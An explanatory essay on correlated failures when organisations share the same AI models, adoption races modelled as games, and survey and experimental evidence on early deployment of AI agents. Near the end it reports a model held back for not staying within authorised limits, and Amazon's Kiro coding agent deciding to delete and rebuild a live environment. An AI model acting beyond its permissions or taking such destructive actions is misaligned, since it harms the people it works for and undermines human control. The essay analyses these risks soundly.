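# Adoption races and correlated failures when many organisations rely on the same AI system

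## What it means for many organisations to rely on one AI system

Businesses, hospitals and public bodies are buying AI products for more and more of their daily work, often in a hurry to keep up with competitors, and products from different vendors can run on the same underlying model. Suppose a bank buys software to check loan applications, a hospital buys a tool that summarises patient records, and a software firm buys a coding assistant. The buyers have never dealt with one another and use three different vendors, but each vendor sends its customers' requests to the same model, run by one company. If that company's service goes down, loan officers, nurses and programmers lose their tools at the same moment. If the model tends to miss the word "not" in long documents, the same error can appear in a credit file and a discharge letter.

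Failures in several organisations are correlated when they coincide more often than they would by chance. Suppose each of the three tools is out of service one day in a hundred. If their faults are independent, all three are down together one day in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If every outage starts in the shared model, all three are down together one day in a hundred. Each organisation has the same number of bad days either way, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records. The harm comes from the outages happening at the same time. A hospital whose systems are down can send patients to a neighbour, but not if the neighbour's systems run on the same model and are down too.

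### What organisations can share

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once at great cost and that many customers adapt to many uses. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A provider is a company that runs a foundation model and sells access to it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software or in the world, with limited human approval of each step. The bank's software is an agent if it can reject an application or release money on its own, and an adviser if it only drafts a recommendation for a loan officer. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) says the practical difference is whether the system can start transactions or alter business records, since wrong information then does more than mislead a reader.

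The economics of foundation models favour wide sharing. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that anyone who has AI software can easily copy it, which lets a developer spread the vast cost of training over millions of running copies. One provider's customers therefore tend to receive copies of the same model, with the same weaknesses.

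Organisations can share AI systems at several levels. Two hospitals may license the same product. A hospital's record tool and a bank's loan software may be different products built on the same model. The provider of that model may rent its computers from a cloud company that also serves a rival provider, so a hospital that switched to the rival's model would still depend on the same cloud company. The cloud company's computers are in particular data centres, each with its own supply of power and cooling. Models may also share training data, the text and other material from which they learn. Two models trained on the same web pages may both reproduce an error in those pages, but sharing the data does not cause either service to stop.

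Insurers have begun to treat these common layers as a separate risk. Allianz Commercial, the German insurer's corporate arm, counts language models, training data, cloud infrastructure and data centres among the foundations that many AI systems share, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Many buyers hire other firms to supply the technology or train the system, and Zurich's *Embracing AI in a perfect storm* includes a warning that such buyers may have little view of the systems and data inside their own products. A company can therefore look well diversified until its suppliers, technology and customers all turn out to use the same infrastructure, as Ivan Gonzalez, head of corporate insurance at the reinsurer Swiss Re, says in Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken*.

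### Stopping, erring and reacting together

When something that several systems need becomes unavailable, they all stop together. Engineers call the underlying fault a common cause. In 2024 a faulty update to a cybersecurity program disabled about 8.5 million devices. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, cites this incident as an example of shared dependence, although it had no direct connection with AI. The outages of 3 September 2026 caused the same problem for customers of AI services. Such failures are at least easy to notice, since screens go blank and support lines fill up within minutes.

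How much harm an outage does depends on what the customer can still do without the service. Allianz Commercial has a separate category, AI-dependency loss, for events in which AI did not cause the initial fault, but the loss lasted longer or cost more because the organisation relied on AI-driven processes without an adequate fallback. A hospital that has kept staff who can summarise records by hand loses time in an outage, while one that has reassigned those staff may have to postpone treatment.

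AI may also make simultaneous stoppages more likely indirectly. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws, which pushes organisations to update the same systems at the same time. Updating promptly is good security practice, but it also means that a defective update reaches many organisations before any of them has time to find the defect and warn the rest.

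Systems that make the same errors keep running. A bank's loan software, for example, still approves and rejects applications, but some of its decisions are wrong in the same way as those at other banks whose software has the same weakness. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* explains that Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, separates AI risk from ordinary cyber risk because inaccurate predictions, biased automated decisions and gradual loss of accuracy can all cause harm in a system that nobody has compromised. A single bank sees only a few odd cases. Someone has to compare cases across banks to see the pattern, and by then the error may have gone on for months.

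Organisations that use similar AI models can all react in the same way even when the models make no error. If fifty funds use similar models to manage their holdings, a piece of bad news could lead every model to recommend selling the same bond. Selling may be sensible for a fund that acts alone, but when all fifty sell at once, the price collapses and every seller does badly. Jón Daníelsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, fears that a manageable shock could become systemic before anyone has time to respond, because institutions with similar models would react at machine speed. His comments accompany a study of company risk disclosures, which does not test how trading models behave, so the argument needs other evidence.

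Testing one system in isolation is a poor way to find this last problem. The bond-selling model passes such a test because its advice is good if other funds do something else. Hammond and colleagues make a related but more general complaint that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

### Why a cascade is a different thing

A cascade is a failure that spreads because one system's fault causes the next one's, whether or not the two share a component. Suppose the bank's loan software fails, a building company does not get its money, and the company misses a delivery to the hospital. The hospital would have missed out on that delivery even if it and the bank had used entirely different models. The test for a cascade is whether the hospital would still have failed at the same time if every connection between it and the bank had been cut.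 If so, the two failures had a common cause, and if not, the failure cascaded.

Which protection is worth paying for depends on this distinction. A second model from an independent provider protects the hospital against an outage at its usual provider, but not against the missing delivery, for which it needs spare stock or a second supplier. Real events often combine the two kinds of failure, because when an outage hits many firms at once, a cascade can start at any of them.

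Some published figures on growing interdependence concern cascading links. The study on which Daníelsson commented, by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, covered 91 of the hundred largest American companies and found 24% more connections between the risks they reported than in 2019. According to Cueto, these are causal links, in which one risk leads to another, and AI adoption and dependence on supply chains drove the increase. The figure is based on what companies write about their risks, so it could rise because the economy has become more tightly connected or because companies describe those connections more thoroughly. It does not measure how many failures occurred.

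### Concentration and correlation

On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a study of how losses from AI could spread from one company to many. It describes two mechanisms. Concentration risk arises when organisations depend on common providers, models or infrastructure, so one disruption can affect many of them. Correlation risk arises when apparently separate systems have similar data, architecture, decision logic or behaviour, and so fail in similar ways even without a common provider or outage.

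Both mechanisms produce correlated failures, but "correlation risk" refers only to the case where the systems are similar without sharing a supplier. The researchers' main warning is about companies that buy from several suppliers and believe they have spread their risk. These companies are less exposed to an outage at any one provider, but they may have done little about errors that all their suppliers' models share.

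The bank, the hospital and the software firm of the opening example fall somewhere between the two definitions. They share a model, which is concentration, but if it garbles negations, there is no disruption to report. The fault comes to light in the way the researchers associate with correlation, through claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits at organisations with no visible tie. The practical difference between an outage and a shared error is therefore at least as important as who supplies whom. Failover, which means switching to a backup system or provider when the main one fails, starts when somebody notices the failure, and a system that confidently returns wrong answers gives no sign of one.

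The researchers then sort AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The mildest zone contains limited losses with clear causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover. The second contains risks that have identifiable causes but affect many companies at once, and a provider's outage would fit there. The third contains errors that are hard to understand and for which it is unclear who is liable or how the system reached its decision. The worst contains systemic risks whose scale and causes hardly anyone could determine in advance. A risk can move between zones as adoption, controls and the ability to recover change. For example, an unexplained misreading at one bank could become a systemic risk simply because other banks buy the same software.

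All this is based on 50 interviews that the St. Gallen researchers held between July and September 2026. They interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, in fields ranging from underwriting and claims to cybersecurity and law. People who handle claims are well placed to notice odd resemblances between cases. But the executives share an employer, and Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that Zurich commissioned the study. An insurer has a commercial interest in how its customers think about risk.

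The study does not measure how often systemic AI failures occur or what they cost, as Business Quarter notes, and it gives no failure probabilities for the four zones, a limitation that Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) also notes. Press accounts differ in how strongly they state the central claim. Moneycab says that different AI products mostly rest on similar data and architectures, whereas the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) reports the more cautious finding that seemingly independent systems can share weaknesses. Interviews support the cautious wording. To measure how often two models are wrong about the same things, researchers have to ask both the same questions and compare the answers.

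### Agents that are copies of one another

Hammond and colleagues raised the concern about agents in particular almost two years before the Zurich study. In their report, they classify what can go wrong when many advanced AI agents interact. One heading is network effects, meaning that small changes in a network's agents, or in the connections between them, can dramatically change the behaviour of the whole group. Under that heading they list "Homogeneity and Correlated Failures" separately from the propagation of errors, which matches the division between common causes and cascades.

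Hammond and colleagues also allow for dangers that come from agents' general incompetence or vulnerability, regardless of their goals. These dangers matter for uniform agents because a thousand copies of a purchasing agent can make the same bad order on the same morning without intending to cooperate or being able to communicate. They only have to receive similar inputs and process them identically. Because they are agents, they send the orders before a person has looked at them. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, so they were warning about a future situation and drew part of their evidence from older systems.

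Uniformity has advantages. A widely used model gets more testing than an obscure one, and its provider can repair a fault once for every customer. Suppose the shared model in the opening example fails on one day in two hundred, while three separate models would each fail independently on one day in a hundred. With the shared model, each buyer has half as many bad days, but all three are down together 5,000 times as often. Whether sharing is better overall depends on how much worse it is for the three to fail at once than on different days. Formal work on algorithmic monoculture, the state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model, has shown that a group can be worse off even when the common choice is the more accurate one for each member.

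Competition affects both the quality and the variety of the AI systems that organisations install. In an adoption race, firms deploy a technology earlier than they would choose to if their rivals were not doing so, which is different from the race between laboratories to build it. Allianz Commercial calls the pressure to deploy AI quickly enormous, and Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act autonomously to have an advantage over systems that wait for a human. Firms in a hurry put agents to work before anyone has found and repaired their weaknesses, and firms that have picked the same few models share the same weaknesses.

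## Why rivals deploy AI agents before they are ready

A game with two firms shows how competition can lead both to deploy AI agents they know are unreliable, even though each firm bears the losses from its own agent's mistakes.

### A game between two firms

Two rival firms each earn 10 when neither uses AI agents. If one deploys an agent and the other waits, the firm with the agent takes business worth 4 from its rival, perhaps because it can answer customers at night. The agent is immature, and its failures cost its user 2 on average. If both firms deploy agents, neither takes business from the other, but each still loses an average of 2 to failures.

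| | Firm B waits | Firm B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| **Firm A deploys** | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If firm B waits, firm A earns 12 by deploying and 10 by waiting. If B deploys, A earns 8 by deploying and 6 by waiting. A therefore earns 2 more by deploying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both deploy and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms may foresee this outcome, but a firm that waits alone earns only 6.

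If failures cost 5 instead of 2, both firms wait. A firm that deploys alone now earns 9, less than the 10 it gets by waiting, and a firm that follows its rival earns 5, less than the 6 it gets by waiting. In general, a firm deploys when the business at stake, g, is greater than c, the expected cost of failures minus whatever the agent saves. Both firms lose by deploying whenever c is above zero, so the trap covers every value of c between zero and g. A better agent can therefore leave both firms poorer. If improvements cut c from 5 to 3, both firms switch from waiting to deploying, and their earnings drop from 10 to 7.

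The game also assumes that the deploying firm gains exactly what its rival loses. If the deploying firm instead has to cut its prices to win the customers, it might gain only 1 while the rival still loses 4. With failures costing 2, neither firm wants to deploy first, but each would deploy if the other did. Both could then wait indefinitely, or both could deploy because each expects the other to. A believable promise to wait would solve this problem, but it would be useless in the original game, where each firm does best by breaking the promise.

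Suppose each immature agent also does damage worth 3 to outsiders, such as loan applicants it wrongly rejects. This damage is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. It does not affect either firm's choice, because each counts only its own money. When both deploy, the firms lose 4 between them and the outsiders lose 6. A firm without rivals would also install an agent that saved it 1 and cost outsiders 3, so this part of the harm does not require competition. If the law made firms pay for the damage, an agent in the original game would cost its user 5 instead of 2, and both firms would wait.

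The number of competitors can matter too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an adoption race in which the AI works well and the damage comes from layoffs. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and some of that spending would have gone to firms in the same sector. A firm that automates a task keeps all the savings on wages but, with N equal firms, bears only 1/N of the lost sales. A monopolist bears all of the lost sales, so it has no reason to automate too much. The more firms there are, the further each one automates beyond the level that would maximise their joint profits. In one illustration with very many firms, they automate twice as much as that level. The illustration assumes that workers spend half their income on their own sector's products, which is a lot for any single industry, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

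### Moving early to avoid being second

Real firms also choose when to deploy, and an agent that is not worth having today may be worth having next year. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) modelled this choice in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Preemption means moving early to keep a rival from moving first. In the model, adopting a new technology becomes cheaper over time, which is a reason to wait, but the first firm to adopt earns extra profits until the other follows. Each firm can see what the other does, and neither can commit to a date.

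*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) explains how competition to be first leads firms to adopt earlier than the best date. Suppose a firm that was certain of going first would choose month 12, and that being first in that month is worth 5 more than being second. Each month earlier reduces the first firm's earnings by 1, and for simplicity the second firm's earnings stay the same. If A plans to adopt in month 12, B can adopt in month 11 and earn 4 more than it would as the follower. A would then prefer month 10, and so on. The undercutting stops at month 7, when being first is worth no more than being second. One firm adopts then and the other follows at a later date that suits it, but both earn the same because adopting so early has used up the whole advantage of being first.

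Fudenberg and Tirole's firms both earn more once both have the technology than they did before, so unlike the firms in the two-firm game, they are right to adopt it eventually, but they adopt it too early. If a firm deploys an agent in month 7 that would have been ready in month 12, it endures five months of avoidable failures.

This result depends on several conditions. If firms can commit to adoption dates in advance, as in an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, the first to adopt keeps its advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole show that when the gain from preemption is small enough, the firms may adopt together at a late date that suits both. They also show that the threat of preemption equalises earnings between two firms, but not generally among three or more. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* describes a market in which demand grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile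 enough, two rivals adopt together at the date that is best for society.

Evidence from older technologies is mixed on whether rivalry speeds adoption. Hoppe cites David Genesove's study of American daily newspapers, which were adopting offset printing presses in the 1960s. Where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, as one would expect if rivalry speeds adoption. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. Firms can also be very slow to adopt major advances. The basic oxygen furnace for steelmaking dates from 1949, but no major American producer used it until 1964.

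### When only falling behind is punished

Preemption needs a reward for being first. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, builds a model around a penalty for being below average. The theory, still preliminary, is about individuals who let AI do their reasoning and gradually lose the ability to check it. Each person's payoff in a period is

u = y − χ × max(0, ȳ − y)

Here y is the person's own output and ȳ is everyone's average output, which serves as the competitive benchmark. The pressure parameter χ (chi) sets how much a person loses for each unit of output below the benchmark, for example through lower wages or a worse ranking at work. There is no bonus for exceeding the benchmark. With an output of 8 and a benchmark of 10, the payoff is 8 if χ is 0, 7 if χ is 0.5 and 4 if χ is 2.

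The same formula could describe a firm whose customers compare it with the rest of its industry. Suppose each firm produces 10 without an agent and 12 with one, but the agent later causes losses of 3. If no firm has an agent, the benchmark is 10, and a firm that deploys one gets 12 − 3 = 9, so it prefers not to. If every firm has one, the benchmark is 12. With χ at 1, a firm that abstains falls 2 short of the benchmark and gets 10 − 2 = 8, which is worse than the 9 it gets with an agent. Either situation can last, although every firm gets 10 without agents and only 9 with them. With χ below 0.5, no firm would deploy an agent, whatever the others did.

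Meng concludes that people adopt more AI than a planner would choose for them all, but competitive pressure plays a smaller part in the derivation than one might expect. In equilibrium everyone's output equals the average, so nobody incurs the penalty, and Meng derives each person's choice as if χ were zero. The proof of over-adoption relies on two other effects that users ignore: each user's adoption makes a general AI failure more damaging and weakens society's ability to catch AI errors. Competitive pressure does affect the size of the tax that Meng recommends. As the example with firms shows, a penalty can keep adoption high even if nobody incurs it, so the formula supports a stronger role for competition than Meng's derivation gives it.

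Pressure can also keep a race going after an AI failure. Someone whose own skills have faded may then find that using more AI is the quickest way to meet an output target. Meng calls this a false-correction loop. It happens when immediate output is worth more to the person than recovering the lost skills.

### The race to build advanced AI

People often talk about the race between AI laboratories and the race between their customers as if they were the same thing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Two rivals each decide whether to deploy such a system first. The prize is V, deployment costs I, and the system turns out to be safe with probability π. If it is not safe, a catastrophe costs each side D, whichever of them deployed the system.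 The follower gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever the prize V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). With S = 0, π = 0.8 and I = 8, a rival prefers to lead when the prize is above 10. If D is 100, however, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 35. At a prize of 20, the leader expects to lose 12 but deploys anyway because the follower expects to lose 20. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the suicide region, and it widens as D grows.

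This argument assumes the rival will accelerate and leaves out the comparison between leading and both holding back. It also needs two assumptions that fit adopters badly. The first is that the winner takes nearly everything. A bank that installs an AI loan assistant a year late keeps most of its customers. If the follower kept 30% of the prize in the numerical example, the threshold for deploying would rise from 10 to 25, and with an equal split nobody would gain by going first.

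The other assumption is that failure hurts the follower as much as the leader. When a firm's agent sends out wrong invoices, that firm pays the refunds and loses customers, some of whom may go to a rival that waited. Tan shows that a loss borne only by the leader does not cancel out. Adding a private loss of 40 to the example, with the follower's share back at zero, doubles the threshold from 10 to 20. Tan proposes imposing such a loss to remedy the laboratories' race, by making developers forfeit capital if they deploy an uncertified system. Adopters already face private losses, so their race should respond to the risk of failure in a way that the race in Tan's model does not.

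Latecomers are also in a better position when the technology is for sale. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, found that a tiny head start can be enough to shut out a rival that cannot leapfrog the leader. An adopter can leapfrog by buying a newer model from a provider. It may also know more about its competitors than a developer does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies whose research creates a common risk of disaster and who can observe their rivals' internal progress only after a delay. It is harder for a firm to hide that it uses agents to serve customers, though outsiders may not know how well the agents work.

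Some harm from adoption is still shared in the way Tan describes. In the earlier example of fifty funds whose models all recommend selling the same bond, a fund that refused to use such a model would still own the bond when its price collapsed. Refusing would not protect the fund, so even the risk of a large collapse gives it no reason to refuse.

### Whether it pays to wait

If products improve quickly, a firm may do better by waiting, even when today's version is already useful. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying now, waiting, and running a pilot, a limited trial that teaches the firm something without committing it. A firm that deploys now builds its processes around today's models and captures only part of later improvements. Suppose today's agent is worth 10 a year, next year's version will be worth 20, and installing either version costs 14. A firm that installs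 now and captures a fifth of the improvement earns 10 this year and 12 next year, or 8 after the cost of installation. A firm that waits earns 20 − 14 = 6. If next year's version will be worth 30 instead, deploying now yields 10 and waiting yields 16, so waiting becomes the better choice.

A pilot can do better than either. If it costs 2 and makes the firm a fifth better at using whatever it installs next year, it yields 36 − 14 − 2 = 20. The case for waiting is weaker for firms that can switch models cheaply, because they get most of the later improvement even if they adopt early. Hoppe describes some supporting evidence from makers of printed circuit boards, who were less inclined to adopt a new process when they were unsure how much the technology would improve.

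The usual argument for deploying early is that firms learn by doing, since real customers and untidy records expose problems that a trial does not. Tewari's model allows for this. If a year of full use made the firm 50% better at using agents, deploying now would yield 17, more than the 16 from waiting but less than the 20 from running a pilot first. The model leaves out rivals, however. In the example, if a competitor could take business worth more than 3 from a firm still running its pilot, deploying at once would become the better choice.

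Waiting also lets a firm learn from others' mistakes, provided someone notices them. Hoppe describes models in which the first adoption reveals whether a technology is any good, so every firm wants another to go first. In one, two firms race if success is likely and wait if it is doubtful. A small drop in the chance of success can turn the race into a waiting game and leave both firms better off, because they stop wasting money by rushing. Hoppe also cites research on 50 product markets in which later entrants did better on average than pioneers, almost half of which failed. Those pioneers were launching new products, which is riskier than using a new tool to make an existing one.

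A firm loses more by waiting if the customers who leave never come back. In the two-firm game with a failure cost of 5, both firms wait when the business at stake is worth 4. If that business stays with the early firm for three years, the amount at stake is 12, and both firms deploy. But customers who stay with a supplier for years are also harder to poach, so this argument is strongest in new markets, where people have not yet settled on a supplier.

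Liability and reputational damage make failure worse for the firm responsible, and they stop the race if they are severe enough. They work only if the victim discovers the error and can trace it to the firm, which is difficult when nobody can explain how a system reached its decision. A firm may also receive less blame if its rivals have failed in the same way. Managers may underestimate the danger as well. In Meng's model, people estimate the risk of an AI failure from how often they have seen one. If they lower their estimate by a tenth after each period without a failure, an initial estimate of 30% falls to about 10% after ten such periods, while the true risk rises because everyone relies on AI more. Meng acknowledges that someone who understood the whole process would not be so easily reassured.

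Investors can push companies to deploy early, against the pressure from the courts. A company can announce this quarter that it has deployed agents, while any failures will come to light later, perhaps under different managers. In the game where failures carry a loss of 5, an announcement worth 2 to the people who decide is enough to restart the race. Announcements can also change what shareholders expect of other companies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give the example of the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A competitor still running a pilot then has to explain to its own shareholders why it needs more time.

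## Evidence on early adoption and its results

The two-firm game predicts that firms with close rivals will deploy unreliable agents sooner than firms without close rivals. A direct test would compare similar firms that face different levels of competition. Most of the evidence on AI agents is less direct and comes from a laboratory game, surveys of managers, and accounts of deployments that went wrong.

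### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

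Winners who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race, but losers faced no such risk. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and it was half that for a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% version and 56.4% in the 90% version. The gambles they had picked in an earlier task did not predict their choices in the race.

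The scoring may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 points, with a ninth of the maximum risk of losing them. That is worth about 103 points on average when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, so the higher maximum hardly deters anyone who wants to get slightly ahead. It matters more to someone who always chooses Unsafe, whose average falls from about 49 points to 12. Most participants chose Unsafe far more than once, so the scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

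The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two versions. But these participants played later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. When the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

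The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern is that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than a reaction to the rival. In a second statistical model that allows for such differences, the association is less than half as strong and falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057).

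The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for each step they trailed by. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis controls for the player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

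Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population of players who follow simple strategies, two of which copy the opponent's last move. Two copiers who both start with Safe stay safe for the whole race, and two who both start with Unsafe never stop. If only one starts with Unsafe, they take turns playing it, so a single early shortcut could keep a race unsafe. When players respond strongly to payoffs, the model favours copiers who start with Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and copiers who start with Safe at 90%. But the real participants behaved almost identically in the two versions, and the model fits the data best when payoffs have very little influence on which strategy people adopt.

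Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The Unsafe option paid more in each round whatever the opponent did, so a person playing alone might have chosen it too. As in Tan's model, the winner takes all, an assumption that fits AI laboratories better than their customers. Losers also faced no setback, whereas a late adopter's agent can fail too. Participants' reaction to a rival's last move is the result most likely to apply to adopters, who can often see what their competitors have installed.

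### What the surveys count

Three large surveys of companies give some idea of how quickly agents are spreading: *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), and McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Main result on agents |
|---|---|---|
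| Ransbotham and colleagues | 2,102 people in 116 countries, spring 2025 | 35% of organisations had adopted agents and 44% planned to soon |
| Deloitte | 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries, August to September 2025 | 21% had mature governance of agents |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels, May to June 2026 | 40% of large firms were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier |

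The 35% is hard to interpret because "adoption" can mean several things. Ransbotham and colleagues ran the survey for *MIT Sloan Management Review* with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consulting firm that sponsored it and employs three of the five authors. In its press release, BCG describes the 35% in one place as having "begun using" agents and in another as "exploring" them. The report's appendix distinguishes between piloting, some adoption and extensive adoption, but its chart for older kinds of AI counts pilots as use, so the 35% may include companies that were only running trials. In the same survey, only 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organisation. Many of the agents these companies use therefore probably prepare work for a person to approve.

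McKinsey asked a more precise question, about systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", and asked it separately for each business function. The 40% applies to firms with annual revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up agents in at least one function. Among smaller firms the share stayed at 22%. The shares are much lower for any single department. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the most common place, and 3% in manufacturing. The results are weighted by each country's share of world output, so they describe large economies better than the typical firm.

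The 35% from 2025 and the 40% from 2026 do not form a trend, because the surveys asked different people different questions. The increase from 27% to 40% in McKinsey's own figures is better evidence that large firms are moving quickly, but it does not show whether their agents were ready.

Deloitte's figure appears to measure companies' readiness to govern AI agents. In an article about the survey, Deloitte says mature governance involves limits on the decisions an agent may take alone, monitoring that flags odd behaviour in real time, and a full record of the agent's actions. About four in five companies lacked such arrangements, but many of them had few agents to govern. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, cites another result of the same survey, that almost a quarter of companies were using agents at least moderately.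 The two percentages don't show whether these were the companies with mature governance. If they were, there would be little to worry about, but if the two groups did not overlap at all, every company that relied on agents would lack proper controls.

Deloitte surveyed only people directly involved in their company's AI projects, which excluded companies without any. Deloitte, BCG and McKinsey also sell advice on AI, and a manager who reads that competitors are moving ahead, or that most companies lack controls, has a reason to hire them. This may affect which questions the firms ask and which answers they put in the headline, but it is no reason to think that the figures are false.

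### Pressure from rivals and other reasons to adopt

Surveys in which managers say they feel pressure to use AI are weak evidence of competitive pressure, because the pressure can come from elsewhere. Deloitte quotes a healthcare executive who describes people "pressured to do something with AI without a real plan" but does not mention rivals. Jeff Reihl, the technology chairman of LexisNexis Legal & Professional, told Ransbotham and colleagues that AI was changing so fast that his company might have to do "a quick catch-up". He could have meant catching up with competitors or with the technology itself. Even a manager who fears a competitor might have installed the same agent just as soon without that fear. The study of newspapers and offset presses avoided this problem by comparing newspapers with and without a local rival.

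Some companies acquire agents without really deciding to. Ransbotham and colleagues say that software vendors are adding agents to products their customers already use, so companies get agents before working out how to manage them. At the oil company Chevron, which has standardised on one vendor's platform, more than half the workforce has access to AI tools and through them to agents. Margery Connor, its chief data and analytics officer, says a person always reviews the output. A company without that rule could acquire an immature agent in a routine software update. This could happen even if the company is not in an adoption race, though its vendor may be racing other vendors.

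Official statistics do not show a general rush among American firms. According to the US Census Bureau, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would not be using AI until 2031. These figures cover AI of every kind, so the share using agents must be lower. Most American firms are small, which helps explain why this rise is slower than the jump McKinsey reports among large companies. If there is a rush, it is among large companies, but they also have more money and technical staff, so their speed alone is not a sign of competitive pressure.

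Many companies also struggle to move AI beyond the trial stage. In Deloitte's survey, only 25% had put at least 40% of their AI experiments into regular use, although 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. Deloitte says that a project planned for three months can take 18 when the company has to connect it to its existing systems. McKinsey's respondents also overestimated the pace of change. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year, but only 14% of the 2026 respondents said that it had. These delays do not prove that managers are cautious, because a company that is eager to win a race may still be held up by its old software.

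OpenAI provides a clearer case of deliberate restraint. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI has strong competitors and much to gain from a release, so competition does not always push a company to release a model with a known fault. However, this case concerns the race between developers, not the race between adopters. OpenAI also had an earlier version to sell in the meantime, and it had test results showing the fault. A firm that buys an agent may have no comparable evidence, so it may not know that it has a reason to delay.

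### Deployments that went wrong

In November 2025 Reuters reported on an internal memo in which Amazon recommended that its engineers use Kiro, its own AI coding tool, and said it did not plan to support additional outside tools. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had played a part in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. According to the newspaper, engineers had let the tool make changes to a system, and it had decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment.

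Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a manual change. The interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second such outage in its cloud business. But it introduced new safeguards, including a rule that a colleague must review access to live systems.

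The two accounts disagree about blame more than about events. In both, an engineer used an agent with wider permissions than it should have had. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage. But deciding what an agent may access, and who must approve its actions, is part of deciding whether it is ready for use. The new review rule suggests that Amazon's earlier controls were too weak for a tool that can make a drastic change by itself.

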